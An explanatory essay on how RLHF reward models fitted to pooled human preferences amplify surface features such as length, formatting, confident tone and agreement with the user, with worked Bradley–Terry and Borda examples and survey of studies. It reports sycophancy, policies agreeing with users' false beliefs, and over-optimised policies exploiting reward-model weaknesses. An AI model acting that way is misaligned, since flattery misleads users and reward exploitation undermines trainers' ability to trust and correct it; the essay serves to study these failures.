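# Why reward models trained on pooled human preferences amplify surface features, and how the drift accumulates over training rounds

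## How choices between two answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. After early training on large amounts of text, a model can continue almost any text, whether or not the result is helpful. Developers then show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. They fit a scoring model, called the reward model, to these choices and train the language model towards answers with high scores. The language model is called the policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

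The method is standard in the industry and has known side effects. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, list a bias towards length among the method's commonly reported failures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else, often grows stronger after preference training. A reader can notice length or agreement without checking whether the answer is right.

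### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. What makes it stand out so well?" The developers sample two answers from the policy. One agrees and explains, in a warm, fluent paragraph, that the wall stands out because of its enormous length. The other corrects the user, explaining that no human-made structure is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice together form a preference pair. This is a mixed pair because only one answer has the feature of interest, which here is agreement with the user.

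OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes reward data covering about 33,000 prompts, labeled by about 40 contractors. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded every possible pair of those answers, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Any two labelers agreed on average 72.6% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed more than a quarter of the judgments.

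All those judgments are pooled into one dataset, and the reward model trained on it gives each answer a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses tools from voting theory, explains that this pooling assumes raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared view rather than real differences in what they want.

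The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Once the developers have trained it, it stands in for the raters. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case, none with a human label), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at the Great Wall answers at this stage, so the raters' preferences affect the policy only to the extent that the scores reflect them.

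The cycle can then start again, with answers from the updated policy, new choices and a new reward model. OpenAI mentioned repeating the cycle but drew most of its comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) made the cycle a regular procedure, with a newly trained model each time. A team that repeats the cycle has to decide what to carry over. Wolf and colleagues compare keeping old preference pairs with discarding them, averaging earlier reward models with using only the latest, and starting from the last policy with going back to the original.

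### What the scores mean

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. Suppose 60 raters in 100 choose the agreeing answer about the wall. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so a reward model that fits this pair exactly will score the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher than the correction. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). Each pair raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the adjustment is largest when the model currently scores the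 rejected answer far above the chosen one.

Adding 5 to the scores of both answers changes nothing observable. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves both the predicted choices and the best policy the same. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the comparisons do not settle whether a 3 on the Great Wall question beats a 2 on a question about tax. Developers fix the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets it at the average score of answers that the labelers wrote themselves.

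The comparisons determine the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, but we can't tell from a difference of 0.41 what caused it. The loss is the same whether the sixty raters believed the myth, liked the agreeing answer's friendlier tone, or preferred it because it was longer and looked more thorough.

### Training against the scores

Maximising the score alone would drive the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to rate highest, sensible or not. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which the training round starts:

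maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, y an answer drawn from it, and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how heavily departures from the reference policy are penalised, so 1/β measures the strength of optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a larger β in their papers means stronger optimisation.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

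This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Call the policy on the right π_opt. A little algebra turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, namely zero, when π equals π_opt.

The optimum therefore reweights the answers the reference policy already gives. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, and for any two other answers to the same prompt, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(score difference/β). In the wall example, suppose the reference policy gives only two answers, agreeing with the user 30% of the time and correcting him 70% of the time. With a score difference of 0.41 and β = 1, the odds of agreement go up by a factor of 1.5, and the new policy agrees 39% of the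 time. With the same rater preferences but β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the policy agrees 96% of the time.

Real training only approximates this. Wolf and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps with β set to 0.0001, a value at which the formula would put almost all the probability on the single top-scoring answer. A finite run may not get that far, so the length of training matters as well as β. Past some point, the learned reward may keep rising while the answers get no better, a failure known as over-optimisation.

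Best-of-N uses the same scores without changing the policy. It samples N answers, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N favors high-scoring answers more strongly, much as a smaller β does. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used this method to prepare chat data for one of its models. NVIDIA sampled several answers from GLM-5, another developer's model, and kept the one its own reward model ranked best.

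Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed form for the optimal policy to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training can then use the preference pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still relies on the rater's choices and the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the reward is now implicit in the policy.

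### What "amplify" can mean

A surface feature is a property that a reader can judge without checking the content, such as length, layout, tone, expressed confidence or agreement. Such a feature can carry real information, since a longer answer may cover more and a user who is right should be told so. Shapira and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. They measure agreement regardless of truth, and count it as sycophancy only on prompts where the user's belief is false. A reward model can therefore be right to score longer answers higher on average, but it goes wrong when it raises the score for length by more than the added completeness justifies.

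The claim that preference training amplifies surface features leaves open what one is comparing with what, and there are at least three candidates.

Suppose that raters with an hour and an encyclopedia would choose the correction about the wall 95 times in 100, but the actual raters chose it 40 times. The data is therefore distorted, relative to considered judgment, before anyone fits a model to it.

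The reward model's scores may also differ from the labels it was trained on. It has to fit thousands of prompts from a limited number of pairs, so it may learn a general rule like "agreement scores well" and give scores that imply a 70 to 30 split where the raters split 60 to 40. It may just as easily err in the other direction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar mismatch at Anthropic in 2022. The models improved during training, but the ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices did not match the reward model's predictions.

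Finally, drift is the change from the reference policy to the trained policy. In the example, agreement rises from 30% to either 39% or 96%.

These comparisons can easily give different results. A policy that agrees 39% of the time has drifted towards agreement but still agrees less often than the raters chose agreement. At 96% it exceeds the raters' rate too, yet no component has malfunctioned, since the scores reproduce the labels exactly and the optimiser has solved the problem its designers set. A better-fitting reward model would not help here, though better labels or a heavier penalty would. Shapira and colleagues therefore analyse the step from labels to reward separately from the step from reward to policy. In their idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, the second step can enlarge a tilt towards agreement that is already in the reward but cannot create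 one.

### Where preference rewards remain in use

Much of the reinforcement learning done in 2025 and 2026 needs no rater, because a script can check the result when a maths problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, with learned reward models used for open-ended prompts. Models are often trained with both. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained first with checkable rewards and at the end with supervised and preference-based methods to improve its language, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

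NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main training stage with 21 environments under the heading of verifiable rewards, a separate stage for software engineering, and then RLHF. The reward model starts from Alibaba's Qwen3 and learns from pooled human choices in a preference dataset called HelpSteer 3, parts of a collection of votes from LMArena (a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers), and some newer data. NVIDIA used this reward model in the RLHF stage and throughout the 21-environment stage, which includes chat and safety, so human preferences also played a part in the stage labeled "verifiable."

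Readers cannot tell from an algorithm's name where its labels come from. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports a DPO stage in which the preferred answers are the correct ones. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single-score reward model with a generative one, which reasons about an answer before grading it. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by written criteria and a small set of human annotations. This reduces the dependence on pooled raters but does not remove it, and a model, like a person, can overvalue a confident tone.

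NVIDIA still relies on learned preferences for ordinary conversation. It trained the chat specialist behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* through several iterations of RLHF. Its engineers saw larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Reward models that reason before they score reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model on top of Ultra.

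## What raters' choices record, and what pooling them keeps

A rater comparing the two answers about the Great Wall can immediately see which is longer, which is friendlier and which takes the user's side. Checking whether the wall is visible from the Moon takes a few minutes of searching, and a question about drug interactions may require training the rater doesn't have. OpenAI's contractors ranked as many as nine answers to a prompt at a time. Under those conditions, it makes sense to judge answers by appearance, provided that appearance is some guide to quality.

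Suppose each of 100 pairs has one right answer and one wrong one, and the more confident answer is right in 60 of them. A rater who cannot check anything does best by always choosing the confident answer, since that is right 60 times and guessing is right about 50 times. But the labels then favor confidence in all 100 pairs. They overstate how well confidence predicts correctness because nothing in them shows which 40 choices were mistakes.

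### Errors that a confident tone hides

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) compared errors that crowdworkers marked in model answers with annotations by experts to see how well raters find mistakes. They added instructions before the prompt to make the answers more or less assertive, and had annotators rate each answer's assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5.

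The crowdworkers underestimated how often the answers contained factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. However, the instruction that lowered assertiveness also raised the rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%, and annotators tended to rate simple answers low on assertiveness, so assertiveness and complexity are hard to separate. The result is more convincing because it also appears when one sorts the answers by their rated assertiveness and ignores the instructions. The experts found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates did not vary significantly with complexity.

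Raters seem to care about correctness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that a person's judgment of whether an answer is correct agrees almost perfectly with their judgment of its overall quality. If that is right, and a confident tone also makes answers look more correct, a rater who tries to reward only correctness will still reward confidence. Telling raters to care more about accuracy would then do little, though giving them time, sources or expertise might help more.

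Raters also seem to penalise expressions of uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence on biases in preference data and cites two studies in which human raters did so. An honest "I'm not sure" can therefore lower an answer's rating in two ways, by making the answer less appealing and by making the rater more likely to notice its errors.

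### How many choices a preference for length reproduces

One way to gauge raters' preference for length is to count how often they chose the longer answer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach. A language model read 1,000 labeled pairs and proposed rules that might explain the choices. The researchers tested 400 of these rules, selected those that looked like biases, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply each to about 13,000 human choices.

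Most of those choices came from Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs), a website later called LMArena, and PRISM (7,490 pairs), in which a deliberately diverse group of participants talked to models about values and controversial subjects. The table gives the share of human choices that each rule reproduced among the pairs where it applied, with the number of those pairs in brackets.

| The rule picks the answer that… | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
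|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% (97.1% of pairs) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |

Random guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices. In Bradley–Terry terms, 57.1% and 57.7% correspond to score differences of 0.29 and 0.31, a mild preference that applies to nearly every pair. In a third dataset, AlpacaEval, with 648 pairs, the length rule reproduced only 52.2% of the choices. The labels contain much stronger preferences than the one for length. Raters rejected the vaguer answer about three times in four, and specificity is closer to what one would want them to reward. Raters preferred a definitive stance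 in Chatbot Arena but not in PRISM, where many questions have no settled answer.

GPT-4o-mini applied the length rule by judging which answer was "overly" long, not by counting words. The rule's wording is unflattering, so a rater who wanted more detail is unlikely to have described the choice that way. Findeis and colleagues also state that their method finds correlations. A rule can reproduce choices that raters made for other reasons, and longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in content.

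Some of the preference for length is sound. Lamparth and colleagues cite one study that separates the information in an answer from its length and finds that part of the link between length and preference reflects real content. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model evaluators on answers in many languages, loosely supports this. The human evaluators slightly preferred longer answers, and this preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the very long answers contained gibberish, which would mean the raters were judging content as well as length.

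In other settings, length does not track quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise preferences over answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, while preference scores fell as safety-critical quality rose. This finding concerns pairwise preference as a measure of medical answers, so it does not show how the average rater treats length on easier questions.

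### Agreement, and the person who wrote the prompt

The best-known evidence on agreement with the user is a regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data by 23 features, and fits a Bayesian logistic regression to predict which answer the rater chose. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features were enough to predict raters' choices almost as accurately as the far larger model did.

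With other features held constant, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. This match was consistently one of the most predictive features when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis. The regression does not distinguish agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tried to separate the two cases. It re-examined three datasets, Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and the newer Community Alignment, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the effect's size differed between datasets, and the largest margins often fell where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can contain local pressure towards agreement, whose direction and size depend on the validity of the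 claim, the user's openness, the subject and how annotation was organised. This weakens the common explanation that raters simply prefer flattery. Raters may still have a smaller bias towards it that matters on some prompts, perhaps those asking for personal advice, since people in experiments preferred and trusted sycophantic advice of that kind.

Shapira and colleagues give two explanations for why a rater would reward agreement with a false belief. The rater may like an answer that is supportive or lets the user save face, even without sharing the belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and choose the agreeing answer because it looks correct, which they call self-agreement.

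The explanations lead to different predictions about how the choice of rater affects the labels. Someone who asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon almost certainly thinks that it is. If that person also rates the answers, the comparison goes to a rater with the misconception, whereas an independent rater may know better. So if self-agreement accounts for much of the tilt, labels from people who wrote the prompts should favor agreement more than labels from independent raters, and policies trained on the prompt writers' labels should be more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture, but they did not test it.

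Comparing existing datasets would not settle whether the conjecture is true. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, while the annotators of HelpSteer2, an earlier edition of NVIDIA's preference data, rate answers to prompts that mostly came from other people's conversations. But the two groups also differ in their topics, instructions and pay. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, with enough false-premise prompts to detect a difference. The conjecture is plausible, and such a test looks inexpensive by the standards of the field.

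### Why Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by average win rate

The Bradley–Terry formula treats differences between raters as random. When raters know and want different things, fitting the formula still produces scores, and there is an exact result about how those scores rank the answers.

Halpern and colleagues consider a single prompt and a pool of possible answers, with both answers in each pair drawn from that pool. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, the probability that a random rater chooses it over a random answer from the pool. (Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the count as a voting rule in the eighteenth century.) If the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give every answer any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers exactly by their Borda counts.

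The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can reduce the loss. For an answer y, this requires that

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z)

where z runs over the pool and σ turns a score difference into a Bradley–Terry probability. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is the real one, so the two must match for every answer. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises. An answer with a higher real win rate must therefore have a higher score.

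This argument does not require the raters' choices to obey the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes it useful for a mixed population. Its other conditions are strict, though, and no real reward model meets them.

A constructed example shows what the rule does. Let the pool for the wall question hold equal numbers of blunt corrections, gentle corrections and evasive answers, and let the raters rank them like this:

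- 45% prefer blunt to gentle to evasive.
- 10% prefer blunt to evasive to gentle.
- 45% prefer gentle to evasive to blunt.

Raters prefer the blunt correction to each of the other two answers by 55 to 45, and the gentle correction to the evasive answer by 90 to 10. The average win rates are 55% for blunt, 67.5% for gentle and 27.5% for evasive. Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the gentle correction first, although a majority would choose the blunt one over it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also report the classic complaint that the rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

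In this example the result also depends on what else is in the pool. The gentle correction leads because it easily beats the evasive answers. If those make up less than an eighth of the pool (with two answers of the same kind counted as a tie), the blunt correction takes first place without any rater changing an opinion. Since the pool usually consists of the policy's own answers, the policy's habits influence the scores before raters express any view. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about near-duplicates. A language model can produce many paraphrases of one answer, some wordier than others, and the number of copies in the pool can change the scores of all the other answers.

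Many developers first take a majority vote among several raters and train only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting then follows a different rule, named after Copeland, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The blunt correction wins both of its contests, so it would come first. Two teams could therefore collect identical opinions and train towards different answers because only one of them took majority votes before training.

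Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the Borda result for RLHF. The reward model averages over what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but does not appear in the data. This includes the rater's identity, their knowledge, and the aim they had in mind, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. From preference pairs alone, a model cannot distinguish a population whose members all have the same slight preference from one split into two opposing groups of unequal size.

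### Two constructed populations

This example uses invented numbers and exact arithmetic to show how averaging over hidden context affects a surface feature differently from a substantive one.

In a hypothetical example, raters disagree about a substantive trait, such as a willingness to take sides on a moral question. Half of them give the trait +1 in log-odds and the other half give it −1. All of them also give a longer answer +0.3, close to the tilt that the length rule implies for Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Each rater therefore cares more than three times as much about the trait as about length.

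When two answers differ only in the trait, half the raters choose the one that has it 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time. The average is 50%, so the pooled log-odds are zero. When two answers differ only in length, every rater chooses the longer one 57.4% of the time, and the pooled log-odds are 0.30. When one answer has both the trait and the extra length, the two halves choose it 78.6% and 33.2% of the time. The average is 55.9%, which gives log-odds of 0.24. Length therefore adds between 0.24 and 0.30 to the pooled log-odds, and the trait alone adds nothing.

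The Borda count gives the same result. With four answers in the pool, one for each combination, the two long answers tie with an average win rate of 54% and the two short answers tie at 46%. A reward model fitted to these choices would score answers by length alone, even though no rater cares most about length.

The raters in the second population have no conflicting preferences, but only 20% of them can check whether an answer is correct. Those raters choose the correct answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, and the rest pick at random. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 50%, or 57.6%, which lowers the log-odds to 0.31. Correctness then affects the pooled preference about as much as length does in the first population.

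The correct answer wins less often if raters who cannot check favor some feature of the wrong answer instead of choosing at random. If every rater adds the 0.3 for length and the wrong answer is longer, the correct answer wins just 51% of the time. If the wrong answer also agrees with the user, and every rater adds another 0.4 for that, the wrong answer wins 58% of the time. About 37% of raters would then have to be able to check for the correct answer to win half the time. That 58% is nearly the 60 to 40 split in favor of the myth that the Great Wall example assumed, even though every rater here who knows the facts strongly prefers the truth.

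### How much of this is the fault of pooling

Pooling did not create the bias towards surface features in these examples. Every rater already had the +0.3 for length, so a reward model trained on one person's choices would have learned all of it. Pooling reduced it slightly, to 0.24, in the comparison where the trait differed too.

Pooling raters' preferences can cancel out the traits they disagree about, so that the reward depends mostly on visible traits they agree on. Whether this is a loss depends on the trait. If half the users want a model to take sides on moral questions and half do not, a score of zero is a defensible compromise, though neither half gets what it wants. A score of zero is a bad result when the disagreement is about a matter of fact and half the raters are mistaken.

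In the second population, by contrast, the problem is that most raters can't check correctness and so give it no weight. The 0.31 comes entirely from the minority who can. The pooled score is worse than that minority's judgment but better than a typical rater's. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the estimate of 0.31 more precise but no larger. To do better, a developer would have to find the raters who can check, or record who they are and give their choices more weight.

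Using expert raters does not remove disagreement either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers under a shared rubric. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks.

### Pairs that raters dispute

The first constructed population assumes that raters disagree about substance and agree about length, which is easy to test. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that keep each annotator's individual judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five people scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed on which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference.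 By this measure, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing several for each pair. Verbosity was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, and errors in an answer to only 14% and 24%. Raters therefore disagreed over length more often than over errors, and they don't all prefer the same length. Findeis and colleagues found a hint of this variation in PRISM, where rules fitted to one regional group favored concise answers and rules fitted to another often favored more detail, although those samples had only 30 and 80 pairs.

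This changes the first example without overturning it. Suppose that 65% of raters give a longer answer +1 and 35% give it −1. The longer answer wins 57% of the time, just as it would if everyone gave it +0.28, so the labels look the same in both cases and the reward model learns the same preference for length. Pooling keeps only the net preference. Most datasets that have been checked have a net preference for longer answers, so even a large minority of raters who want shorter ones get a model fitted to the majority. In the earlier argument, "what raters agree on" should therefore be "what raters lean towards on balance."

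A majority vote enlarges a net preference among raters. If each rater independently chooses the longer answer 57.4% of the time, a majority of five chooses it 64% of the time, and the log-odds rise from 0.30 to 0.56. If a trait splits the raters evenly, its log-odds stay at zero. This optional step is the only one so far in which combining raters increases the absolute weight of a surface feature. It also increases the weight of correctness in the second population, so the balance between correctness and the surface feature stays roughly the same.

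Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, on majority labels and on every individual label, and the first kind was indeed more decisive. On MultiPref pairs where the annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favored answer a 79% chance of winning, against 67% for a model trained on all labels. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. (They can't fall below 50%, because they always refer to the answer that the model itself scores higher.)

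The main finding Zhang and colleagues report is that reward models separate the two answers in a disputed pair about as sharply as in a pair that annotators agree on, even after training on every individual label. One model, trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they disputed it, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Its scores therefore reflected some of the disagreement, and "about as sharply" is a slight overstatement. But the gap rose again to 1.34 for pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, which is where a score meant for everyone calls for the most caution.

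The idealised account of pooling does not predict these large gaps. If raters split evenly on a pair, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit to just those two answers would give them equal scores. A real reward model has only a handful of labels for each pair and has to generalise from other pairs, and the two answers usually differ in several ways. The gaps might come from a feature that raters favour on balance, such as length, or from a rule that the model learned from other pairs and applies too widely. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, a policy trained against such scores is clearly pushed toward one kind of answer on questions where the raters had no clear preference.

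Developers can keep more of the information. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating that people disagree about the answer. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Developers commonly discard this information instead. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual annotations from the dataset's creators for their study.

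## What reward models learn beyond the labels

A reward model has to apply rules it learned from rated pairs to score answers that no rater has seen, and the raters' choices don't fully determine those rules.

### Many rules fit the same choices

Suppose a reward model gives an answer *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being the longer of the two. In every training pair, one answer is both correct and longer, and raters choose it 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then requires only that a + b = 1. Here are three of the rewards that meet this condition:

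| Points for correctness | Points for length | Predicted chance that a short correct answer beats a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% |

If the correct answers in the training data are always the longer ones, a model that rewards correctness and a model that rewards length can have the same training loss, and testing them on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal a difference. They prefer different answers on pairs that the data lacks, such as a one-line correction of the Great Wall myth and three paragraphs that elaborate on the myth. The data therefore underdetermines the reward. Real datasets contain some short correct answers, which narrows the range of possible rewards, but they also contain many more than two correlated features.

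Something other than the labels must then determine which rule the model learns, and one candidate is the language model it starts from. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which share a training pipeline called Skywork-Reward-V2 but start from different language models. Two of those three have 8 billion parameters, one built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1. The test listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first to last place. On grade-school maths problems, this changed accuracy by 7.5 points for the Qwen-based model and 24.3 points for the Llama-based one. On questions from BIG-bench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the changes were 9.5 points and zero. The two models therefore differed considerably in their sensitivity to answer position, despite sharing a training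 pipeline. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which includes controlled training experiments, attributes some of reward models' value biases to the language models they start from.

### Why length is easier to learn than correctness

A reward model has to learn correctness largely prompt by prompt, because knowing that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon doesn't help it judge an answer about tax. But length works the same way on every prompt, so thousands of unrelated pairs can all strengthen a single rule about it. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut if it predicts the training labels without being the reason for them.

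A reward model can learn to favour a surface feature even when raters have no preference for it. Suppose raters care only about correctness and choose the correct answer 88% of the time. Every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 65% of the time. A reward model that can measure length but not correctness fits these choices best by giving the longer answer 0.63 more reward.

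That reward model learned a real pattern in its data, since length does predict the raters' choices. But when someone pads an answer without making it more correct, the model still raises the score by 0.63, even though the raters would be indifferent to the padding. Like a rater who cannot check facts and goes by appearance, the model uses length only because it cannot identify which answers are right.

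A reward model can learn to favor a surface feature from very few pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing a list from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4. They trained a reward model on the rest and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for list formatting. It favored the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added training pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. When they repeated the experiment with bold text, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 61% and then to 88%.

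However, the setup made the rule unusually easy to learn. The list won in every mixed pair the reward model saw in the filtered data, so 77.5% does not exaggerate the preference in those pairs. In ordinary preference data, lists sometimes win and sometimes lose, and a hundred one-sided pairs would probably matter much less. The experiment still shows that a reward model can adopt a formatting rule from a tiny part of its data when the rest provides no evidence for or against it.

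### Clear-cut pairs and memorised exceptions

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as a reward model widens the score difference on pairs it already ranks correctly. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.13. Widening the difference to 4 points lowers the loss to 0.02. The gradient shrinks as the difference grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep reducing the average loss on obvious pairs without making the model any better at ranking close ones.

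In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured what reward models retain from individual pairs. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, two datasets in which people judged answers to their own prompts. For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. For each pair, they then compared the average probability that models trained on it gave to the user's choice with the average from models not trained on it. A large difference means that the models had memorised the pair and could not have worked out the choice from other examples.

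The researchers next trained a small network to predict these probabilities from features of the two answers, and calculated how much each group of features contributed. In PRISM, the strength of the user's preference contributed 0.35 for pairs the reward model had trained on and 0.11 for pairs it had not. In Community Alignment, the figures were 0.83 and 0.38. The reward models thus fitted clear-cut pairs especially well after training on them, but were much less able to recognise new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules from easy pairs and memorise only the hard ones.

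Part of that result follows from the training method, because the training objective for PRISM required a larger score difference when the user's preference was stronger. Community Alignment offers better evidence because its users only picked a favorite, and the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from other users' choices. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. Developers who stop earlier should get less memorisation.

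Length and complexity showed the reverse pattern, contributing more for unseen pairs (0.36 in PRISM and 0.20 in Community Alignment) than for familiar ones (0.15 and 0.10). In PRISM, the pairs that the reward models had to memorise tended to have a very brief winning answer, sometimes a single word. The models apparently memorised these exceptions but still relied on length for new pairs, and nearly all pairs in RLHF are new.

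This result shows that reward models rely on length when judging unfamiliar answers, but not that they rely on it too much, as Verhoeven and colleagues imply by calling it overgeneralising. Longer answers win 58% of the time, so a reward model that used length sensibly would give the longer answer a 58% chance. Even that model would do better on new pairs where the longer answer won and worse on the others, and memorising a pair would still make its length matter less.

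In PRISM, the most influential feature was which of 21 language models had written the answer. The reward models' input didn't include the author, so they must have inferred it from style. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking, so authorship carried information about quality. But the reward models also used it as a shortcut, and when a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, they often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

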